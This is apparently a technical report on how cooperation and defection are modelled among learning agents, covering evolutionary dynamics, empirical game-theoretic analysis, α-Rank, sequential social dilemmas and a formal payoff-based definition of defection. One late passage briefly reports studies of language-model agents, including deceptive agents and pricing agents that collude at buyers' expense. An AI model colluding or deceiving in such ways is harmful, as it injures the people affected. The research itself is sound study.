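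A model can also combine learning and selection. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) let Q-learners play a public goods game, in which each agent may give up 1 unit of payoff to contribute to a benefit that the whole group shares. Occasionally an agent dies and is replaced by a copy of another, and agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to be copied. The temperature, which sets how much an agent explores, can mutate, so selection acts on it. Mathematical analysis showed that selection may favour more exploration, less exploration or an intermediate amount, depending on the benefit function. With three players and a sufficiently high maximum benefit, selection favoured more exploration once the benefit from two contributions passed a threshold.

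One of their simulations, without selection, shows that inferring incentives from behaviour can mislead. Each contribution returned 0.9 to the contributor, so contributing always lost 0.1. At the temperature used, 0.5, the balance formula for Q-learning would predict contributions about 45% of the time. With a high learning rate and little weight on the future, groups of five contributed about 85% of the time. This is probably because a Q-learner updates only the action it just took, while the formula assumes that it updates all actions equally fast. An agent that contributes while others do too receives a high reward, repeats the action and seldom tries the alternative. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a variant of Q-learning that corrects for this by taking larger steps for rarely chosen actions.

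Mintz and Fu give every agent the same benefit function and the same cost. The selection part of their model requires this, though the learning part does not. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to e raised to its average payoff, so one extra point makes it about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. If the program counted payoffs in half-points, the same advantage would make it about 7.4 times as likely. If the program used half-points for only some agents, selection would depend on the unit of measurement as well as on the agents' behaviour.

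Repeated interaction can make cooperation stable without changing the underlying payoffs. In the model of Russell and colleagues, two partners each follow a fixed sequence of actions, such as defecting once and cooperating ever after, and restart it whenever their actions differ. An agent that exploits its partner must therefore repeat the opening defections. When agents value the future almost as much as the present, a stable sequence needs at least (T − R)/(R − P) + 1 opening defections, rounded down. The running example needs one, but it would need two if T were 5, because a greater temptation to defect must be offset by a longer run of opening defections. The population may not settle on the best of these sequences, because it tends to reach those with longer openings from a wider range of starting points. The model relies on its assumption of a single symmetric payoff matrix because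 the agents imitate one another.

Apple patches that grow and shrink need a model with changing states. In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Learning in Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and colleagues (2026) analyse actor-critic learners, which use one component to choose actions and another to estimate how good each state is. If the second component learns much faster than the first, the policy in each state follows a replicator equation, with long-run value in place of immediate reward. An optional bonus for randomness adds an exploration term like the one in Q-learning. Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a prosperous and a degraded state. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b₁ in the prosperous state or a smaller b₂ in the degraded one. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation leads back to the prosperous one.

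Without the bonus for randomness, universal defection is always stable. Cooperating only in the prosperous state is stable if γ > c/b₁, where γ is the discount factor, and cooperating in both states is stable if (b₁ − b₂)/c > 1/γ. With b₁ = 3, b₂ = 1.5 and c = 1, these conditions become γ > 1/3 and γ > 2/3, respectively. A moderate bonus can keep agents from getting stuck in universal defection, so that they reach a mostly cooperative state from any starting point, but too large a bonus makes them act at random.

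The general model gives each agent its own reward function, and only the example has symmetric payoffs. The general stability condition requires each agent's chosen action to be the one it values most, so two agents with different costs and benefits must each meet the condition separately. Multiplying all of one agent's rewards by five leaves c/b₁ and the thresholds unchanged. When the bonus is present, it acts as the temperature, and whether it counts as moderate depends on the size of each agent's rewards.

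## Measuring a game by playing trained agents against each other

The replicator equation and related models require a payoff matrix. A Prisoner's Dilemma is defined by its matrix, but researchers can't work out from the rules of the apple game how many apples an aggressive neural network will pick against a peaceful one. They have to let the two networks play, count the apples, and analyse a small game that uses the averages as payoffs. This method is called empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA). Many studies then apply evolutionary dynamics to the measured game.

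### From simulated play to a payoff table

Wellman and colleagues describe the method as a loop that starts with a simulator, a program that can play the game with any strategies the researcher supplies.

1. Choose a few strategies for each player, such as hand-written rules or trained policies.
2. Choose some profiles (a profile is one strategy for each player) and simulate each of them many times.
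3. Average each player's payoff over the runs of a profile. The averages form the empirical payoff matrix.
4. Solve this small game, for example by finding its Nash equilibria.
5. Add strategies that might do well against the solution, and return to step 2.

Wellman and colleagues work through an example in which three goods are auctioned one after another to three bidders. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They simulated every distinct combination of fractions 10,000 times. When all three bidders used 0.3, each earned 51.5 on average. A bidder that alone switched earned 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7, so all three using 0.3 is an equilibrium of the measured game.

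It may not be an equilibrium of the auction itself, because the averages contain sampling error and the loop has tried only three strategies. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) that if every measured payoff is within ε of the true one, a player at an equilibrium of the measured game can gain at most 2ε by switching strategy in the true game. Its current payoff may be ε lower than measured, and the payoff from switching may be ε higher. If researchers had measured the running example to within 0.2 apples, no agent could gain more than 0.4 apples by switching. But this bound covers only the strategies in the table. A bid of 0.2 might do better than a bid of 0.3, and more simulations of the same three strategies would not show this.

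Early studies mostly used hand-designed strategies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, generate strategies with reinforcement learning instead. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that the algorithm solves the game among the policies found so far, trains a new policy for each player as a best response to that solution, and adds it to the payoff table. Each addition creates new profiles to simulate. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the method's main computing cost and notes that existing versions often run for more than 100 rounds even in Leduc poker, a much simplified form of poker.

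### How symmetry shrinks the table

With three bidders and three strategies there are 3³ = 27 profiles. In a symmetric game, however, it matters only how many bidders use each strategy, and not which ones. That leaves ten profiles, and a table with one row for each is enough to describe the whole game. Researchers call it a heuristic payoff table. Here is the one for the auction, with the payoffs that Wellman and colleagues measured and a column for the number of profiles that each row replaces:

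| Bidders using 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Profiles replaced | Payoff to 0.3 | Payoff to 0.5 | Payoff to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 51.5 | – | – |
| 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
| 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 3 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 0, 3, 0 | 1 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 0, 2, 1 | 3 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
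| 0, 0, 3 | 1 | – | – | 22.0 |

The row in which each bidder uses a different strategy replaces six profiles, because three different strategies can be assigned to three bidders in six ways. In general, a table for n players with k strategies has C(n + k − 1, n) rows instead of kⁿ, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The table has 28 rows instead of 729 for six players with three strategies, and 11 instead of 1,024 for ten apple gatherers with two policies.

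Some shortcuts for very large games also depend on symmetry. Deviation-preserving reduction, for example, replaces a game of 21 agents with a game of three players. Each player decides for one agent and treats each of the other two players as ten agents that all act alike. Wellman and colleagues report that an analyst used it on financial markets with up to 216 agents, and that the error it introduced was small compared with the model's ordinary variability. They also note that the reduction makes sense only if the agents are interchangeable.

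A researcher may therefore assume symmetry simply to save computing time, without intending to compare one agent's gain with another's. The assumption is equally strong either way, because each row of the table holds only one payoff per strategy, so two agents with the same strategy must earn the same on average. Tuyls and colleagues note that earlier empirical studies were limited to symmetric games, and that one workaround was to ignore the differences between types of player and average over them.

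Averaging can hide a conflict of interest. Suppose agent 1 has the payoffs of the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) and agent 2 has R = 3, S = 2, T = 2 and P = 1. Agent 1 always earns one more apple by defecting, and agent 2 always earns one more by cooperating, so the only equilibrium is for agent 1 to defect and agent 2 to cooperate. The averaged payoffs are R = 3, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 1, and under these neither agent would have a reason to prefer one action to the other.

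The remedy is to count strategies separately for each type of agent, as in a role-symmetric game. Tuyls and colleagues use a separate table for each of two roles. Six fast and four slow gatherers with two policies each need 7 × 5 = 35 rows, which is more than the 11 needed if all ten were interchangeable but far fewer than the 1,024 needed if each were treated individually.

### Solving the measured game by evolution

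In 2002, William Walsh and co-workers at IBM analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents, using both equilibrium analysis and evolutionary dynamics. According to Wellman and colleagues, later research split between these two approaches. A group at the University of Michigan concentrated on equilibria, and the name empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) came into use around the same time. Researchers in Maastricht, and later at DeepMind, applied replicator dynamics, encouraged by the discovery that simple reinforcement learners follow the same dynamics.

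Combining the two methods takes one extra calculation, because the replicator equation uses each strategy's expected payoff in a mixed population, while the table lists payoffs only for whole numbers of players using each strategy. Suppose 70% of bidders use 0.3 and 30% use 0.5. The probability that a bidder's two opponents both use 0.3 is 0.49, that one uses each is 0.42, and that both use 0.5 is 0.09. Weighting the table's payoffs by these probabilities gives an expected payoff of 47.3 for bidding 0.3 and 42.1 for bidding 0.5, so the lower bid spreads.

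With dozens of strategies, the paths of the replicator equation become impossible to draw and hard to interpret. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, propose a simpler evolutionary process that yields a ranking. Each player's position in the game (its slot) has its own population of m individuals, all of which start with the same strategy. Very rarely, one individual switches to a different strategy, and its population-mates may then copy it. Before another mutation occurs, the new strategy has either taken over that population or died out. The probability that it takes over is

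ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is the new strategy's payoff minus the old one's while all other populations stay as they are. If Δ is zero, the probability is 1/m. The number α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. Repeated mutations carry the populations from profile to profile, and the share of time they spend at each profile in the long run is its score.

In the running example, with m = 50 and α = 1, a single defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.63. A mutation that made no difference to payoffs would succeed with probability 0.02, and a cooperator has practically no chance of taking over a population of defectors. The process therefore spends almost all its time at mutual defection. A larger application ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, from different points in its training. Most of the top-ranked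 snapshots came from late in training, but one from 86.4% of the way through came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

Copying takes place only within a population, so α-Rank compares what two strategies earn in the same slot and never compares one player's payoff with another's. The players can therefore have entirely different reward functions, but the scale of their rewards can still affect the ranking. In the concert game, one player prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the values that Omidshafiei and colleagues use for a game of this kind, the formula assigns half of the time to each concert. If the second player's payoffs are five times as large, it assigns about 99% of the time to the first player's favourite, because the second population then almost never switches away from a concert that both attend. Nearly all changes start in the first population, which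 is less likely to leave its own favourite than the other concert.

For symmetric two-player games there is also a single-population version. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe two individuals with different strategies playing each other, where the chance that one copies the other depends on which earned more. This version does compare the payoffs of different agents. In the Stag Hunt, a hare hunter earns 3 against a stag hunter's 0, so the comparison favours hunting hares, even though two stag hunters would earn 4 each.

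### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied EGTA to social dilemmas among deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to choose their actions. Cooperating is a single move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the apple game, which they call Gathering, it is a property of a whole policy, and an agent has to learn how to do it. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies whose measured payoffs from some starting state satisfy the four inequalities for R, S, T and P.

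Each episode of Gathering lasted 1,000 steps. At every step an agent could move in four directions, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. The agents were independent Q-learners, by default with two hidden layers of 32 units each. They trained for 40 million steps, during which the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10%. The researchers varied how quickly picked apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of play after two hits. They measured aggression by how often an agent fired, relative to the time when both agents were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

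In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward. The reward is higher if both are within it, because two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. As the radius and the bonus for joint captures grew, the wolves more often captured the prey together. Some learned to meet first and hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

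To turn each game into a two-by-two table, Leibo and colleagues chose cooperative and defecting policies according to the environments they were trained in. For Gathering, cooperators came from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from environments with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, cooperators came from environments with a large radius and a large group bonus, and defectors from environments where both were small. The researchers then drew one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player, matched them against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in the corresponding cells. For each combination of environment settings, they repeated this with new draws until the averages settled.

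Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples, which accounts for greed (T > R). Two aggressive agents usually took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had that chance, which accounts for fear (P > S). Wolfpack produced all three classic dilemmas, depending on the settings. Some settings in each game produced no dilemma.

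Defection also depended on properties of the agents. Agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can collect apples without competition. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. They learned to dodge the beam in Gathering and to coordinate in Wolfpack.

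Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills involved. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps agents defect in Gathering and cooperate in Wolfpack. A payoff matrix cannot capture this difference, because both games can yield a Prisoner's Dilemma and someone who saw only the matrices would expect agents to behave alike in both.

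### What the four letters take for granted

The four letters R, S, T and P can represent eight measured payoffs only because each letter is defined as both a payoff to agent 1 and the payoff to agent 2 when their policies are swapped. For example, Leibo and colleagues define T = V₁(D, C) = V₂(C, D), where V₁(D, C) is agent 1's payoff when agent 1 uses a defecting policy and agent 2 uses a cooperative one. These equalities are part of the definition, not experimental results.

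In the experiment, the equations are reasonable only for average payoffs. Any two trained networks differ, so one cooperative policy playing as agent 1 will not earn exactly what another earns as agent 2. But both agents draw their policies from the same two sets and earn rewards by the same rule, so their average payoffs over many draws should be symmetric as long as neither agent has a better starting position.

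If agent 1 earned points for apples and agent 2 for something else, the equations would not hold, however many draws were made. A researcher could still measure all eight payoffs and check each agent's payoffs separately for greed and fear. Agent 1 might then face a Prisoner's Dilemma and agent 2 a Stag Hunt. The third inequality (2R > T + S) would be harder to apply, because reading it as a comparison of group totals means adding the two agents' payoffs together.

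### Labelling policies before measuring payoffs

The researchers decided which policies to call defecting before they measured any payoffs. The formal definition of a sequential social dilemma lets a researcher pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires, and call policies below one threshold cooperative and policies above a higher threshold defecting. Policies between the thresholds receive no label. DeepMind's summary for a general audience, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), goes further and equates tagging the other agent with defecting.

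The payoffs partly test whether the labels are accurate. If the payoffs satisfy the inequalities, the policies labelled "defecting" do create a dilemma with the cooperative ones. In some settings of both games they did not, and there "defecting" means only "trained under scarcity" or "trained with a small group bonus". The payoff table for every setting comes from the same two sets of policies, even for settings in which they never trained, so a policy keeps its label even where its effects change.

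The inequalities require mutual cooperation to beat the other outcomes, but they do not compare the group's total payoff when one agent defects with its total when both do. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2.5, all the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma hold. Yet when one agent is already defecting, the other's switch to a policy labelled "defect" raises their total harvest from 4 to 5 apples. Turner's proposal would avoid this problem by judging each change of policy by its effect on the payoffs.

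Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in cooperation. A wolf that trained with little reward for joint captures may be bad at hunting with a partner, and its low payoff is then weak evidence about its incentives. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* tries to limit this problem by training agents alone first and adding others one at a time, so that they master the environment before facing rivals. It also counts a set of policies as fully cooperative if its total reward matches that of policies trained to maximise the total. This avoids guessing which behaviour is cooperative, but it requires adding up the rewards of different agents.

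### Plotting payoffs for larger groups

A payoff table for N agents with two policies each has 2ᴺ cells. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues replace it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The diagram plots an agent's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. Let R_c(k) be the average payoff of the cooperators in a group with k cooperators, and R_d(k) that of the defectors. If ℓ of the other agents cooperate, the remaining agent earns R_c(ℓ + 1) by cooperating and R_d(ℓ) by defecting.

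One of their games, Cleanup, has five agents, an apple field and a source of water that slowly fills with waste. Apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clean the water. In a simplified version, every agent starts with a harvest of 1 apple. Each cleaner adds 1 apple to every agent's harvest, including its own, but loses 2 apples because it has less time to pick.

| Other agents that clean (ℓ) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
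|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cleaning, R_c(ℓ + 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Payoff from not cleaning, R_d(ℓ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent always earns 1 more apple by not cleaning, but each agent earns 4 if all five clean and only 1 if none do.

The diagram correctly compares one agent's two options, R_d(ℓ) and R_c(ℓ + 1). Hughes and colleagues' written definition instead states greed and fear as R_d(i) > R_c(i), which compares defectors with cooperators in the same group. If each cleaner added 3 apples to everybody's harvest instead of 1, non-cleaners would still earn 2 more than the cleaners beside them. But any agent would earn 1 more apple by cleaning than by not cleaning, so there would be no dilemma. The definition also requires R_c(N) > R_c(0), although a group with no cooperators has nobody to earn R_c(0). Hughes and colleagues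 presumably meant R_c(1), the lone cooperator's payoff. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the inequalities in the same form.

To obtain policies for the diagram, Hughes and colleagues changed the environment. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, they stopped some agents from picking in sparse areas. They also used a small group reward to encourage the remaining agents to cooperate. Forcing the behaviour makes the labels clear, but agents may then have trained on different rewards, so their curves are comparable only if both count the same thing, such as apples. The diagrams showed a dilemma in each game, and the researchers then tested agents penalised for unequal rewards.

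Each point on a curve is an average over several agents, which makes sense only if the agents are interchangeable. In the simplified Cleanup game, a group with three cleaners and two non-cleaners gives each cleaner 2 apples and each non-cleaner 4. Suppose one agent receives ten points per apple and the others receive one. The cleaners then average 8 points and the non-cleaners 4 if that agent is a cleaner, but 2 and 22 if it is a non-cleaner. The cleaners appear better off in the first case and much worse off in the second, although the harvests are identical. Rotating the agents through all positions would restore the order of the curves in this example, but the averages would still hide any agent whose incentives differ from the average.

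*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* sets stricter conditions. Every agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and be better off defecting in at least one situation. These two conditions compare payoffs only within each agent. The third requires the total reward to rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others do, which means adding all agents' rewards with equal weight. In experiments on a version of Harvest, groups of two to four agents kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven picked them all and had nothing left to harvest.

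### How researchers use the method in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure has carried over from small neural networks to large language models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measures the payoffs of three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2 and feeds them into the replicator equation to find out whether deceptive agents would displace cooperative ones. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) does something similar for sellers that set prices, using a payoff table with six strategies and 40 runs per cell. In the best outcome for both sellers, each gets a payoff of 0.31, which is close to the monopoly level of 0.34 and well above the competitive level of 0.22. Neither seller can gain by switching to another strategy in the table. The two sellers have equal costs and the table is symmetric. The outcome is cooperation between the sellers, but the table does not include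 the buyers who pay the higher prices.

Other studies cannot assume that the players are symmetric. In *Game of Phones* (2026), one language model plays a phone scammer and another plays a "baiter" that tries to counter the scam. The two roles have different strategies, and each cell of the table holds only the scammer's average payoff, which the analysis assumes the scammer maximises and the baiter minimises. This is enough to find an equilibrium, but if one player's gain is always the other's loss, their total payoff never changes, so neither can defect against the group.

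Policies may also come from agents trained with different reward functions. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, trained agents to colour the regions of a grid so that neighbouring regions differ. They produced eleven styles of play by adding rewards for preferences, such as warm colours or large regions. For the payoff matrix, they scored every agent by the rules of the game alone, to ensure "a common ground". They played each pair of styles 5,000 times and ranked the pairs with α-Rank. The matrix therefore shows how well the styles solve the shared task, not how much reward each agent would earn under the function it trained on.

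Their ranking also shows how sensitive the method can be. Both players choose from the same styles, so swapping the two styles in a pair should not change its score. Yet one pair scored 0.42 while the reversed pair did not make the top six. Either one player had a slight advantage or the averages contained noise. The payoffs they report for the game's equilibria, 3.15 and 3.21, are so close that a small error could easily reverse their order.

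α-Rank is still a standard option for the solving step of PSRO, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) compares it with other methods. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) belongs to a line of work that replaces the payoff table with a game tree, which can also record the order of moves and what each player knows when moving.

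Researchers still use Schelling diagrams for larger groups. *SocialJax* plots them to check that its environments are social dilemmas, and Guo and colleagues use the same framework for language models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. They tested eight models, mostly in teams of five copies, and reported the average return per agent. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents cleaned, which a team's average alone would not show. In a mixed group of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone but lowered its own return by doing so.

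## A formal definition of defection

Labeling a policy "defecting" because it fires often, or because it comes from agents trained under scarcity, does not establish whether the agent gains at the others' expense. Turner's *What counts as defection?*, posted on 12 July 2020, proposes a test that uses only payoffs. It formalizes the already common idea that a player defects when it increases its own payoff at the expense of the group. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science's *Defection* similarly describes an action that can raise an individual's payoff "but that results in a socially inefficient outcome". Turner knew of no earlier attempt to formalize the idea, and he credits Michael Dennis with proposing the formal version.

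### Personal gain and social loss

The definition applies to a normal-form game and needs two more inputs. One is a reference profile s, which gives every player's strategy before anyone switches. The other is a utility weighting, a number αⱼ ≥ 0 for each player j. Player i's action a is a defection against s and this weighting if

uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) (personal gain), and

Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) (social loss).

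Here uⱼ is player j's payoff and s₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of all players except i. Only player i switches, and the sum includes player i's own payoff. With equal weights, social loss means that player i's gain is too small to fully compensate the players who lose.

In the running example (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), with equal weights, both agents start by cooperating. If agent 1 then defects, its payoff rises from 3 to 4 apples and agent 2's falls from 3 to 0. The total drops from 6 to 4, so both conditions hold.

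If agent 1 is already defecting and agent 2 switches from cooperating to defecting, agent 2 gains 1 apple (from 0 to 1), agent 1 loses 3 (from 4 to 1), and the total drops from 4 to 2. Many people would call this self-defence, but it is also a defection, because the definition depends only on the effect of the switch and not on who defected first.

Conversely, some moves named "defect" do not meet the definition. Turner gives a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 8 and the other payoffs unchanged. An agent that abandons mutual cooperation gains 5 apples and its partner loses 3, so the total rises from 6 to 8 and there is no social loss. If the partner then retaliates, it gains 1 apple and the first agent loses 7, so the retaliation is a defection. Every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma contains at least one opportunity for defection. If 2R > T + S, leaving mutual cooperation is a defection. Otherwise,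 T + S ≥ 2R > 2P, and the lone cooperator defects by switching, because its payoff rises from S to P while the total falls from T + S to 2P.

The encyclopedia's wording concerns the outcome, whereas Turner's definition concerns how an agent's change of action affects the total payoff. In the earlier variant with P = 2.5, an agent that responds to defection by defecting raises the total, so it has not defected in Turner's sense, even though the outcome is inefficient.

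The weights also determine who belongs to the group, because a player with weight zero drops out of the sum. In Turner's example, a spy who leaks secrets benefits Russia and the spy but defects against America. Similarly, a seller who undercuts a rival may defect against the group of two sellers but not against a larger group that includes the buyers. The examples below use equal weights unless otherwise noted.

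### Games without defection

In a common-payoff game, an action that gives one player a personal gain raises everyone's payoff by the same amount. Since no weight is negative, the weighted sum cannot fall, so the action cannot cause a social loss.

The payoffs in a constant-sum game always add up to the same total, as when two gatherers divide a basket of ten apples. With equal weights, the weighted sum is also constant, so neither agent can defect by lowering it. Defection can occur if the weights differ. For example, if agent 2's payoff counts double, agent 1 defects by taking one more apple, because the weighted sum changes by 1 − 2 = −1.

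At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, so no action meets the condition of personal gain. Two agents at mutual defection in the running example therefore have no opportunity to defect, however little they harvest.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no player worse off. If no payoff falls and no weight is negative, the weighted sum cannot fall, so a Pareto improvement is never a defection. Every defection therefore hurts at least one other player, but an action that hurts another player is not always a defection, as the example with T = 8 shows.

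Joel Leibo remarked to Turner that the results for common-payoff and constant-sum games capture the proverb "all's fair in love and war". In *question about defining alignment in simple setting*, Turner describes these two kinds of game as the usual extremes of aligned and opposed incentives, and asks how to measure what lies between them. Counting opportunities for defection would not measure this, because neither extreme has any. Defection requires players whose interests partly conflict but who can also create or destroy something together.

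The common-payoff result also confirms that "identical reward functions" cannot mean shared rewards if defection is to be possible. An agent rewarded for every apple that anyone picks may still fire at its partner and lower the harvest, but this is a mistake rather than defection because it lowers the agent's own reward too.

Payoffs need not be fully shared for defection to disappear. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, let agents commit in advance to giving one another a fixed proportion of their rewards. Suppose each agent in the running example keeps a share k of its harvest and gives the rest to the other. Whatever the other agent does, defecting still brings in 1 more apple and costs the other 3, so it changes the defector's final payoff by

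k × 1 − (1 − k) × 3 = 4k − 3.

This is negative if k is below 75%, so neither agent has a reason to defect. Their payoffs become identical only at k = 50%. The transfers move apples between agents without changing the total, so they remove the personal gain from defecting but not the social loss. Willis and colleagues measure how hard it is to make cooperation worthwhile by the largest share that agents can keep without having a reason to defect.

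Turner also defines cooperation, as players maintaining a profile despite an opportunity for defection. By this definition, two gatherers who keep the peace in the running example are cooperating. Two hunters who are certain of each other and hunt a stag together are not, because they are at a Nash equilibrium and have no opportunity to defect. Teammates with a common payoff are not cooperating either. The definition fits the idea that cooperation means resisting temptation, but it is narrower than ordinary usage. It also excludes the policies that *SocialJax* offers as examples of cooperation, at least if we judge them by the common reward they trained on.

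### Uncertain partners in the Stag Hunt and Chicken

In some games, whether a move is a defection depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. Turner's Stag Hunt has R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 2. Let p be the probability that the other player hunts stag. A player who hunts stag earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and one who hunts hare earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Switching from stag to hare therefore changes the player's own average payoff by 1 − 2p, which is a gain if p is below 1/2.

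The other hunter earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p if the player hunts stag, and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p if the player hunts hare. The switch thus costs the other hunter 1 + 2p. Adding the two changes gives

(1 − 2p) − (1 + 2p) = −4p,

so the total falls whenever p is above 0. Hunting hare is a defection if 0 < p < 1/2. If p = 0, the player still gains, but the other hunter loses exactly as much and the total stays at 4. If p is 1/2 or more, the player has nothing to gain.

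No player in this game can defect when the other's action is certain. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare loses 1. If only one hunts stag, that hunter's switch to hare gains them 1 and makes the other lose 1. If both hunt hare, they are at an equilibrium. Turner considers this a good fit, since hunters fail to catch the stag because they are uncertain about each other, not because they want to exploit a reliable partner.

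For any symmetric Stag Hunt, the range in which hunting hare is a defection is

½ · [(P − S) + (P − T)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)] < p < (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

The factor ½ multiplies the whole fraction on the left. The upper limit comes from the personal gain condition and the lower limit from the social loss condition. Since P is at most T in a Stag Hunt, the lower limit is never more than half the upper one. Every symmetric Stag Hunt therefore has a range of p in which hunting hare is a defection, but the width of that range varies.

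| R, S, T, P | Hunting hare raises the player's own payoff | Hunting hare lowers the total | Hunting hare is a defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | if p < 1/2 | if p > 0 | if 0 < p < 1/2 |
| 4, 0, 3, 1 | if p < 1/2 | always | if p < 1/2 |
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | if p < 1/2 | if p > 1/4 | if 1/4 < p < 1/2 |

The middle row is the Stag Hunt from the beginning of the report. There, a hunter who switches from stag to hare defects even if the other is certain to hunt hare, because the switcher gains only 1 while the other hunter loses 2 to competition for hares. In the last row, a hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does, so a hunter who expects the other to hunt hare can switch to hare without defecting.

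Two people who disagree about p may therefore disagree about whether a hunter defected. In the game in the last row, if the hunter's partner had only a 10% chance of joining the stag hunt, switching to hare raised the total payoff by 1.2, so it wasn't a defection. At 40%, the switch was a defection because it raised the hunter's payoff by 0.4 and lowered the partner's by 1.6. If the partner was certain to join, the switch lowered the hunter's payoff by 2 and the partner's by 4. This was the worst case for the group, but it wasn't a defection because the hunter didn't gain. Turner calls a similar case sabotage.

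Chicken can have such a range too. Suppose a driver who swerves earns 0, one who drives on while the other swerves earns 1, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. Driving on earns a driver more than swerving if the other driver swerves with probability above 10/11, and it lowers the total if that probability is below 21/22. Driving on is therefore a defection only between these two values (about 90.9% to 95.5%), which is also the range in Turner's example. Above that range, a crash is so unlikely that driving on increases the total. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), driving on always lowers the total, so it is a defection whenever the other driver is more likely than not to swerve.

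### Choosing a reference profile for trained agents

Turner hoped that the definition would help researchers classify what agents have learned. He objected to how Leibo and colleagues' analysis of the apple game treats firing the beam as defection. He suggested instead choosing a desired profile in which nobody fires, then using the same kind of empirical analysis to find formal defections from it. For two gatherers, this would involve four steps.

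1. Choose a peaceful policy for each agent as the reference profile.
2. Let these two policies play many episodes and record each agent's average payoff.
3. Replace agent 1's policy with the one under investigation, keep agent 2's peaceful policy, and measure both payoffs again.
4. Check whether agent 1's payoff has risen and the weighted sum has fallen.

The researcher would then repeat the last two steps for agent 2. Each whole policy takes the place of a single action in the definition.

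To detect defection, the researcher has to replace one policy at a time. If two aggressive agents trained together and the researcher only watches them play each other, both may earn less than peaceful agents would, and neither seems to have gained anything. In the running example, each earns 1 apple instead of 3. Each agent's aggressive policy is still a defection against the peaceful profile, because it would earn 4 apples against a peaceful partner, but the researcher has to run that match to find out.

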